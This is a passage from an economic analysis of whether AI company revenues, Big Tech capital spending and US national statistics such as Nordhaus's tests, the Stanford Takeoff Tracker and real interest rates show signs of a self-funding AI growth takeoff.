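| Anthropic, 2024 | 0.39 | Year's revenue | Audited |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.59 | Year's revenue | Audited |
| Anthropic, April–June 2026 | 11.6 | Quarter's revenue | Unaudited accounts |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | 17.0 | Quarter's revenue | Unaudited accounts |
| Anthropic, start of 2025 | About 1 | Run rate | Stated by the company |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 9 | Run rate | Stated by the company |
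| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 47 | Run rate | Stated by the company |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 6 | Run rate | Stated by the company |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Over 20 | Run rate | Stated by the company |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Over 40 | Run rate | Reported by You and Bye |

The accounts support Anthropic's run rate for May, since four times its second-quarter revenue is \$46 billion. Four times its third-quarter revenue is \$68 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Price cuts and discounts took about \$600 million off third-quarter revenue, which explains a little of the slowdown. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.6 in a year.

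### Anthropic's computing bill

Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by \$14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. This implies that spending rose from about \$4.4 billion to \$18.8 billion. Revenue grew much faster, from \$2.5 billion to \$33.2 billion, so computing spending per dollar of revenue fell from \$1.72 to 57 cents.

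Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill was about \$10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With \$567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Half of it paid for capacity under short-term contracts, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than capacity it books years ahead. This expense and a \$2 billion charge for matching employees' donations turned a second-quarter operating profit of \$974 million into a third-quarter loss of \$567 million. Anthropic's sustainable growth rate for the quarter was therefore negative. Excluding the donation charge and share-based pay, its operating profit was about \$2.5 billion, a margin of 15%.

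These results are far below what forecasts of a fast hardware loop assume. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs \$2 an hour to run, does the work of a knowledge worker, and earns \$20 or even \$200 an hour, or \$10 to \$100 per dollar of computing. Anthropic earned \$1.70 per dollar of computing in the third quarter. Some of its computing trains new systems instead of serving customers, but even if only a third served customers, each dollar of that third would have earned about \$5.

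Anthropic can cover its computing costs because it rents most of its hardware from suppliers, who have to buy the machines first. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) assumes that AI hardware loses a quarter of its value each year and that investors want a 15% return on top of that. A supplier then needs to earn 40 cents a year on each dollar of hardware, so Anthropic's rent of about \$40 billion a year could support at most \$100 billion of hardware. If Anthropic wanted three times as much computing a year later, its suppliers would have to buy \$200 billion of extra hardware and replace \$25 billion of old hardware. Anthropic's rent would not cover most of that.

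Anthropic has also promised to pay about \$895 billion under contracts that run to 2045, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly, that would cost about \$47 billion a year, which its current revenue could cover. But the payments may not be even. The commitment to Google's cloud alone is \$121 billion, and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, which gives an earlier figure of up to \$114.5 billion, reports that this contract runs only to 2033.

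### Counting each dollar once

Adding up the sales of AI companies overstates what AI earns, because some of those sales are to other AI companies. In the third quarter, customers paid Anthropic \$17 billion, and Anthropic paid about \$10 billion to suppliers such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing. Adding the two amounts gives about \$27 billion, although Anthropic's customers spent only \$17 billion. If the suppliers spend the \$10 billion on chips, including the chipmakers' sales counts it again.

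Google Cloud's revenue doubled to \$30.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. Some of that came from Anthropic, which rents computing power from Google. To avoid double counting, we can count only sales to final customers, or subtract from each company's sales whatever it bought from the others.

Future contracts overlap in the same way. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has promised to buy \$924 billion of equipment, capacity and other supplies. Some of those purchases will probably serve Anthropic, so they can't simply be added to Anthropic's \$895 billion.

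Capital expenditure, a firm's spending on long-lived equipment and buildings, is easier to add up, because usually only the owner of a machine reports buying it. When a large cloud company rents servers from a smaller data-centre company such as CoreWeave, it records the rent as an operating cost. Wachter and Wachter can therefore add the \$38 billion that xAI and four smaller data-centre companies invested in 2025 to the large firms' total without double counting.

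Suppliers also lend to their customers and buy their shares. Nvidia planned to buy \$10 billion of Anthropic's stock when Anthropic went public in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At \$83 A Share In \$81.3B Debut*. If Anthropic spends that money on Nvidia chips, Nvidia's revenue rises by \$10 billion without anyone paying for AI work. Amazon has invested \$8 billion in Anthropic and offers it a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The money from these deals isn't income from AI, though the deals may be good investments.

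### The implied reinvestment rate

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about \$410 billion on capital in 2025. In the spring of 2026 they planned to spend about \$725 billion that year, and by October their guidance was \$720–740 billion. In the third quarter they spent over \$210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's calculations. All these figures come from the companies' reports or plans.

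Planned spending of \$730 billion and yearly generative AI industry revenue of nearly \$200 billion imply a reinvestment rate of about 365%, but a loop that pays for itself can't reinvest more than 100% of its revenue.

This estimate needs two corrections, one downward and one upward. First, some of the spending isn't on AI; Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses. The four firms and Oracle together spent \$155 billion in 2022, before the AI boom, and expected to spend about \$755 billion in 2026. Counting only the \$600 billion increase lowers the implied rate to 300%. Second, only part of AI revenue is available to buy hardware. Anthropic's costs other than computing and donations were about a third of its third-quarter revenue, and the owners of the hardware have to pay for electricity and staff. If half of AI revenue is left for hardware, the rate rises to 600%.

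We can also estimate how fast the hardware could have grown if AI income alone had paid for it. The table uses Wachter and Wachter's spending figures and their 25% depreciation rate. One row counts all of the five firms' capital, and the other counts only the capital bought with spending above the 2022 level.

| Capital counted | Value at end of 2025 | Growth in 2026 as planned | Growth if all AI revenue bought hardware | Growth if half did |
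|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | \$896 billion | 59% | −3% | −14% |
| Extra spending since 2022 | \$279 billion | 190% | 47% | 11% |

Under the first definition, AI revenue wouldn't be enough to replace the capital that wears out. Under the second, it could pay for growth of 11% to 47%, depending on how much goes to other costs. A longer hardware life makes little difference. If servers last six years, as Alphabet expects its own to, the figures in the last two columns would rise by 2 to 8 percentage points.

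Both rows probably make AI's earnings look too high, because the \$200 billion is an annual rate the industry reached only late in the year. But companies also earn money from AI that isn't counted as AI revenue, for example when it makes advertising more effective. This income is hard to measure and may be modest so far. Google's managers have admitted that AI answers and its Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли \$900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Meta expects its Muse system to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year and says this will make it profitable once sales are large enough.

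The planned growth of 59% or 190% therefore mainly shows how much money other businesses and investors are willing to put into AI. It doesn't measure how fast AI capital can grow by reinvesting its own income.

### Where the rest of the money comes from

Until recently, the large technology companies paid for data centres mainly out of profits from advertising, software, retail and ordinary cloud services. These profits no longer cover everything. In the year to September 2026, the four firms' combined free cash flow, the cash left from running the business after capital expenditure, was \$62 billion, down from \$209 billion a year earlier.

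In the third quarter it was below zero at three of them:

| Company | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −\$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | −\$9.1 billion |
| Meta | −\$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | +\$18.6 billion |

The four companies together spent about \$26 billion more than their operations brought in. Their capital expenditure was about \$207 billion on the measure Finance.ua reports, so operations covered roughly seven-eighths of it.

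Outside finance fills a growing part of the gap. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold \$218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. In the third quarter, Alphabet raised \$28.7 billion by borrowing and \$12.4 billion by selling shares, which together equalled about 80% of its capital expenditure. Meta announced plans to sell \$95 billion of securities with backing from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Bank of America expects capital expenditure by the largest data-centre owners to reach \$1,163 billion in 2027 and to exceed the cash their businesses generate by \$163 billion.

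Anthropic is unusual because it has spent little of the money it has raised. It had raised \$141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held \$131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *AI Firm Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge* by Asianet Newsable. Its suppliers and their lenders have paid for most of the hardware it uses. One financing vehicle borrowed about \$35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guaranteed \$29 billion of the debt.

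Anthropic's share sale in November raised about another \$79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Together with the earlier money, this is nearly six times all the revenue Anthropic earned from 2023 to September 2026. Anthropic could now buy a lot of hardware, and it is already planning its own dedicated data centres. But investors would fund most of that growth based on their expectations, which could reverse, as in Caballero's model.

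### What the investment plans imply

The companies' plans may still be reasonable if they are about to earn much more from AI. In a June 2026 paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Wachter and Wachter work backwards from spending to the productivity gain that would justify it. This way of inferring people's beliefs from their choices is called revealed preference.

The paper divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. In the model, a firm buys hardware until another dollar of it earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return investors require. If productivity doubles, the firm wants twice as much hardware. We can therefore infer from a surge in spending how large a productivity gain managers think has occurred.

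With depreciation of 25%, spending of \$155 billion in 2022 would have maintained hardware worth \$620 billion. From 2024 to 2027, the five firms are expected to spend \$2,452 billion. If productivity rises by a factor $m$, that spending has to replace a quarter of the old stock, expand the stock to $m$ times its original size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

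$$\frac{2452}{620} = 0.25 + (m - 1) + 3 \times 0.25\,m$$

This gives $m \approx 2.7$. A smaller gain would mean that the firms were losing money on the investment.

The paper then asks how many more gains of that size might follow. It assumes a 50% chance of one in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030:

| Scenario | Further gains | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
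|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The probabilities are assumptions that represent maximum uncertainty, so only the initial factor of 2.7 comes from the investment data. Even in the singularity scenario, AI adds an average of less than 7% a year to GDP from 2024 to 2030, far below the threshold for explosive growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a much larger change, with millions of AI systems each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. The paper estimates that this would take about three more gains of the same size.

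The return needed to justify today's spending is too low to produce a rapid takeoff. If a dollar of hardware earns 40 cents a year and loses 25 cents of its value, reinvesting all the earnings increases the value of the hardware stock by only 15% a year.

The factor of 2.7 depends on some debatable inputs. The estimate for 2027 makes up 44% of the spending, and none of the five firms had formally announced plans for that year. The result also depends on how much of the spending before the boom was for AI. If only half of the \$155 billion was, and the other half continued unchanged, the required gain rises to about 4.4, although in a smaller sector. The model also assumes that one jump in productivity before 2024 caused all the investment. In that case spending should have been highest at the start, but it has accelerated every year since 2023. Shortages may have delayed some purchases. Firms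 may also be building in advance of gains that haven't happened yet, in which case 2.7 is too high an estimate of what AI has already achieved.

Current sales are also far below what would justify the investment. In the model, the AI sector's yearly output rises from \$870 billion before the boom to \$2,340 billion by the end of 2027. Generative AI alone would need more than seven times its current revenue to account for that increase. Better advertising and cloud services could account for part of it, since the model's AI sector includes much of the five firms' existing business.

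The paper gives a rougher estimate for the period after 2030, that GDP growth will approach about 7% a year once AI makes up most of the economy. It infers this from the low dividends on American shares relative to their prices, which would make sense if investors expected dividends to grow quickly. But American companies also return a lot of cash by buying back their own shares, so low dividends are weaker evidence of fast growth than the paper suggests.

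### The risk of bankruptcy

Wachter and Wachter warn that the five firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their spending. If AI is less productive than managers believe, customers won't pay for the extra capacity. Share prices would then fall, and some firms might be unable to pay interest on their debts. The paper compares this with the late 1990s, when telecom companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. AI investment in 2026 is about 2.4% of US GDP, whereas telecom investment peaked at about 1.5%, but the AI figure includes spending outside the United States.

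The firms could also overinvest even if they are right about the technology. If each expects to win most of the market, together they will build more than the market can use. The paper repeats its calculation for each firm. Amazon's productivity would have to double to justify its spending, while Oracle's would have to rise sixfold.

Bankruptcy wouldn't destroy the servers, and a new owner who bought them at a discount could run them more cheaply. But the bankrupt firm would probably stop ordering more. If hardware depreciates by 25% a year, a stock that isn't added to loses more than half its value in three years.

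### Chips, memory and power

The number of AI chips produced has been doubling roughly every year, according to 80,000 Hours. Spending by the four largest firms has grown almost as fast, rising 84% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The comparison is rough because their spending also covers buildings and power equipment, but it suggests that computing is getting cheaper mainly because chips are getting better, and less because each chip costs less.

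80,000 Hours also estimates that leading AI companies have increased their computing power three to four times a year. Better chips explain part of the difference between this growth and the doubling in chip production. The companies may also be using a growing share of the world's chips, but that share can't keep growing at the same rate once they have most of them.

The high returns that Bloom and colleagues found for chip research built up over decades. When orders double in a single year, some of the extra money goes into higher prices, as Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts suggest. Microsoft also cut its planned 2026 spending by \$5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, not because it was short of money.

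The industry reports shortages of memory chips and electric power. Wachter and Wachter treat power supply and manufacturing lead times as major constraints. At \$12.5 billion per gigawatt of capacity, the hardware would use about 141 gigawatts in their moderate scenario and about 1,020 gigawatts in their singularity scenario. The United States uses a little under 500 gigawatts of electricity on average. But the cost per gigawatt is very uncertain. The paper cites another estimate of up to \$40 billion. At \$40 billion, the same money would buy less than a third as much capacity.

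New sites also take years to come into service. Meta won't start leasing two large data centres, in Texas and Louisiana, until 2028 and 2029. According to capefearadvisors' list of Anthropic's contracts, a campus in Kentucky will deliver its 401 megawatts during 2027 and 2028. AI income spent on sites like these in 2026 won't produce more AI income for at least a year.

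## Looking for signs of takeoff in national statistics

National statistics might show whether AI is changing the rest of the economy, which company accounts can't. A takeoff driven by reinvestment should alter several of these statistics before total output surges. As owners spend their income on chips and data centres, information capital (computers, software and communications equipment) becomes a larger part of the capital stock, and electricity use rises. As machines take over work, the share of national income that goes to owners of capital rises towards 100%. Output per hour of human work grows faster. Real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) rise because capital earns more, and they could rise years earlier if investors expect the takeoff.

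*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, describes the usual order for a major new technology. The technology first becomes better and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and productivity and employment change across the economy only after that. Any one sign of this process can have a cause unrelated to the technology, such as a hot summer that raises electricity use, so economists look at several signs together.

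### Nordhaus's six tests

The economist William Nordhaus tested US data for signs of takeoff in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). The data in his January 2017 revision end between 2012 and 2015. He estimated that the cost of a standard computation had fallen by 53% a year since 1940, but argued that this could transform the economy only if information can easily replace other inputs, above all labour.

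If the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour is above one, capital's share of income approaches 100% and output becomes proportional to effective capital, which counts a machine that does twice the work as two machines. Growth is then

$$g = h + s\,\frac{Y}{K}$$

where $h$ is the rate at which each machine becomes more productive, $s$ is the savings rate and $Y/K$ is output per machine. Since $Y/K$ also rises at rate $h$, growth keeps accelerating. With $h$ at 0.10, savings of 20% and $Y/K$ starting at 0.5, the growth rate is 0.20 at first, 0.37 after ten years and 0.84 after twenty.

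Nordhaus also simulated the approach to this state, with a fixed workforce, machines that improve by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart. As Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out, growth accelerated even though the rate of innovation stayed constant. Wages also rose, by 200% a year in year 80, although workers' share of income was very small by then.

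Consumers could speed up growth too, by spending more of their income on the goods whose prices fall fastest. Nordhaus checked 89 categories of US spending since 1929 and found that the opposite had happened, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. His six main tests concern production:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Close to one | Ambiguous |
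| Rising productivity growth | Peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Rising capital share of income | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Accelerating capital-output ratio | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital | Rising, mostly because of intellectual property | Positive |
| Productivity gains hidden by poor measurement | No broad speed-up outside information technology | Negative |

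The last test works because industries buy computers. If statisticians underestimated how much computers had improved, the industries using them would seem to become more productive for no visible reason.

Nordhaus defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year, which his simulation reached when capital's share of income passed 80%. Extending the trend in that share, he estimated that it would pass 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. He also estimated that information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of the capital stock. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

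The dates are the weakest part of this. In his simulation, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income rises with effective capital to the power of 0.2. For capital's share to go from 40% to 80%, this ratio must rise sixfold, which takes about 13 doublings of effective capital. That would take 78 years at one doubling every six years, but 13 years at one doubling a year. Extending the past trend assumes that capital will keep growing at its past pace, so we can't use it to find out whether a takeoff would change that pace.

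The small starting share of information capital is misleading in the same way. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*, a report on an early draft, put that share at 6–7% of the capital stock. If information capital grew by 50% a year and everything else by 3%, it would make up half of the stock in about seven years. Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that no takeoff had begun by about 2014, but weak evidence of how soon one could begin.

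### The Takeoff Tracker

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched the Takeoff Tracker, a regularly updated set of tests based on Nordhaus's. According to the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, it kept his tests for productivity growth, capital's share and information capital. It dropped two that are hard to measure, the elasticity and hidden productivity gains, and left out the capital-output ratio. It added several others, for a total of twelve indicators.

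To decide whether a reading is unusual, the researchers simulate an economy without a takeoff. They fit a straight-line trend to each indicator, usually using data from 1997 to 2019. They also estimate how long departures from the trend tend to last, since a good year often follows another good year. They then generate many artificial histories that behave the same way, refit the trend to each, and simulate what could have happened after 2019. In these simulations, the indicator fluctuates around its 2010 trend value, as if the trend had stopped that year.

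The researchers compare the indicator's average over the past year with the simulated range. A reading at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence of takeoff, and one from the 80th up to the 95th is mild evidence. At or below the 20th percentile, it is contradictory evidence. Anything else is neutral. The June 2026 edition gave these readings:

| Indicator | Reading |
|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
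| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild |
| Output growth | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Neutral |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, electronics | Neutral |
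| Capital's share along the supply chain, highest industry | Neutral |
| Growth of energy consumption | Neutral |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) concludes that these readings are not decisive evidence of takeoff. Chance alone would produce an average of 2.4 mild or strong readings among twelve indicators, so five is somewhat high. But the two strong readings come from trends that began long before generative AI. A share that has risen by 0.3 percentage points a year since 2010 is now almost 5 points above the flat baseline, even if the rise never accelerated. The researchers use a flat baseline because they count a lasting trend as evidence. The strong readings therefore show that the two trends Nordhaus found have continued, but not that AI has sped them up.

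The two supply-chain indicators are the closest to a direct test of reinvestment. Suppose a \$100 server includes \$20 of wages, \$30 of income to the manufacturer's capital and \$50 of parts, and that half the cost of the parts is wages and half is income to capital. Capital's share along the whole supply chain is then 55%. At 100%, machines would be making more machines with no human labour at any stage. The share for electronics is flat or falling slightly, so there is no sign yet that the industry that makes AI hardware is moving towards production without human labour.

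### The dispute over recent productivity growth

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, draws a stronger conclusion from the productivity figures than the lab does in its tracker. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports his estimate that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He thinks this is the upturn of a "J-curve", the same pattern of early losses and later gains that McElheran and colleagues found in manufacturing. Measured productivity falls at first partly because statisticians don't count training and reorganisation as output.

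Brynjolfsson accepts that it takes several quarters to confirm a trend. He also has a commercial interest, because he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. The Decoder suggests that building data centres, rather than using AI, may explain much of the growth in output. Imports limit this effect, because statisticians subtract them from GDP. Soto and colleagues find that AI-related investment has added meaningfully to US growth since the start of 2025, but that imported equipment offset much of this contribution in some quarters.

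If AI were causing the pickup, the industries that can use it most should be pulling ahead. Productivity does grow faster in information, finance and professional services, but Soto and colleagues find that the gap between them and less exposed industries has been fairly steady over time. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also from the Federal Reserve, concludes that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes.

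Some benefits of AI never appear in GDP. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that Americans get \$172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. That is a lot for a new product, but it is only about half a per cent of GDP, so counting it would not reveal a takeoff.

### Which way the capital-output ratio should move

Nordhaus expected a takeoff to make the capital-output ratio rise faster and faster. The tracker's researchers leave this ratio out because they expect it to fall eventually, possibly after a rise.

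The two predictions mostly apply to different stages. While labour is still needed, capital grows faster than output. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 2, increasing capital tenfold raises the ratio of capital to output from 2 to nearly 6. Companies that build data centres before they have customers raise it further. Once machines can do everything, better technology lets each dollar of capital produce more, which lowers the ratio. In the earlier example with research, $q$ rises from 0.5 to 1.22 and the ratio falls from 2 to 0.8.

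Differences in how capital is measured make the disagreement look larger than it is. Nordhaus counts effective capital, and in his equations its ratio to output rises and then levels off. The number of machines per unit of output falls, because each machine does more. US statisticians adjust for quality, so their figures are closer to effective capital. A rising ratio could therefore mean that a takeoff is near or that companies have built too much, and a falling ratio could mean that a takeoff is well under way or that there is none.

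### What interest rates might reveal

Bond prices depend on what investors expect, so they could give a much earlier warning. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of transformative AI should raise real interest rates whether it goes well or badly. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years, so lenders would want higher interest. They use the earlier saving rule in a different form, $r = \rho + \theta g$, where $r$ is now the real interest rate.

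Suppose impatience is 2% a year and aversion to uneven consumption is 1. If everyone expects growth of 3% a year, the rule gives an interest rate of 5%. If everyone is certain that growth will jump to 30% a year for the last three years of a ten-year loan, the rate is about 12%. But if investors see only a 20% chance of that jump, the rate is about 6%. They give more weight to the future without a takeoff because they would be poorer in it and so value the repayment more. A 20% chance of extinction within the ten years would add about 2 percentage points to the rate.

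Chow and colleagues test the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Payments on these bonds rise with prices, so their yields measure real rates directly. Higher yields came before faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. But these periods overlap heavily, and the American data start only in 1999. Two further tests, based on changes in growth forecasts and on bursts of valuable patents, also support the link, as do surveys of inflation forecasts from 89 countries. All of this evidence comes from ordinary growth rates, so applying it to 30% growth is a large extrapolation.

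In the original forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Markets could well be wrong about something with no precedent. An investor who bets on a takeoff may also have to wait decades for the payoff, and by then she would either have died or value extra money less.

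Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) challenges the theory on the grounds that growth "is not really one thing". Someone who expects only more of today's goods has little reason to save, but she might save a lot if she expected to be able to buy a treatment for ageing. Caballero's model also counts against the theory, because richer owners of AI accept lower returns. By contrast, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) finds that interest rates would rise substantially before transformative AI arrives if people's wealth at that moment determined how much AI labour they controlled, because they would compete for wealth in advance.

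Interest rates also move for reasons unrelated to expected takeoff, such as government borrowing or central-bank policy. Short-term rates are especially misleading, because a central bank that raises them slows growth. The tracker classes the ten-year real rate as neutral, since it is high but within its usual range. This is evidence that markets do not confidently expect takeoff by the mid-2030s, though if investors saw a 20% chance of it, other influences could easily hide the effect on rates.

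Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth would raise future profits, but higher interest rates would reduce what those profits are worth today.

### How much warning statistics could give

Output figures can't register a takeoff until the automated sector is a noticeable part of the economy. Suppose the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year, and that the sector becomes noticeable when it adds one percentage point to annual growth. The time left before total growth reaches 30% is:

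| Growth of the automated sector | Its share of output when noticeable | Its share when total growth is 30% | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 0.5% | 14% | 3.2 years |
| Doubles every year | 1% | 28% | 5.5 years |
| 75% a year | 1.3% | 38% | 7.2 years |

Not all of that time is usable. The first estimate of US GDP comes out about a month after each quarter ends, but later revisions to official data can change the conclusions. Brynjolfsson's argument rested partly on a revision that removed about 403,000 jobs from the 2025 figures. The tracker averages each indicator over a year, which reduces noise but delays the signal. Averaging and confirmation together could easily take a year or more.

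An extra percentage point of growth might not convince anyone either, since productivity growth in 2025 was 1.3 points above its average and economists still disagree about the cause. US growth has exceeded 3.5% in only two years since 2001. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* attributes the growth in 2004 to the start of the housing bubble and the growth in 2021 to the recovery from the pandemic. If the sector triples annually, waiting for it to add three points instead of one would take another year and leave about a year before growth becomes explosive.

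Investment figures move earlier, and Soto and colleagues suggest watching data-centre construction because companies put up the buildings before they fill them with computers. Those figures are rising quickly, but they don't show whether AI income or outside investors are paying for the buildings. Capital's share along the electronics supply chain would be better evidence that the loop was closing, but calculating it requires input-output tables, and the US tables come out most of a year after the year they describe.

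The amount of warning also depends on the kind of takeoff. A loop that has to build factories and power stations would leave traces in construction, machinery orders and electricity use for several years. Rapid software improvement on existing computers might leave almost no traces. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, called for preparation to begin before the effects are clear. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) quotes Anton Korinek, an organiser who was on leave at Anthropic, as saying that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".
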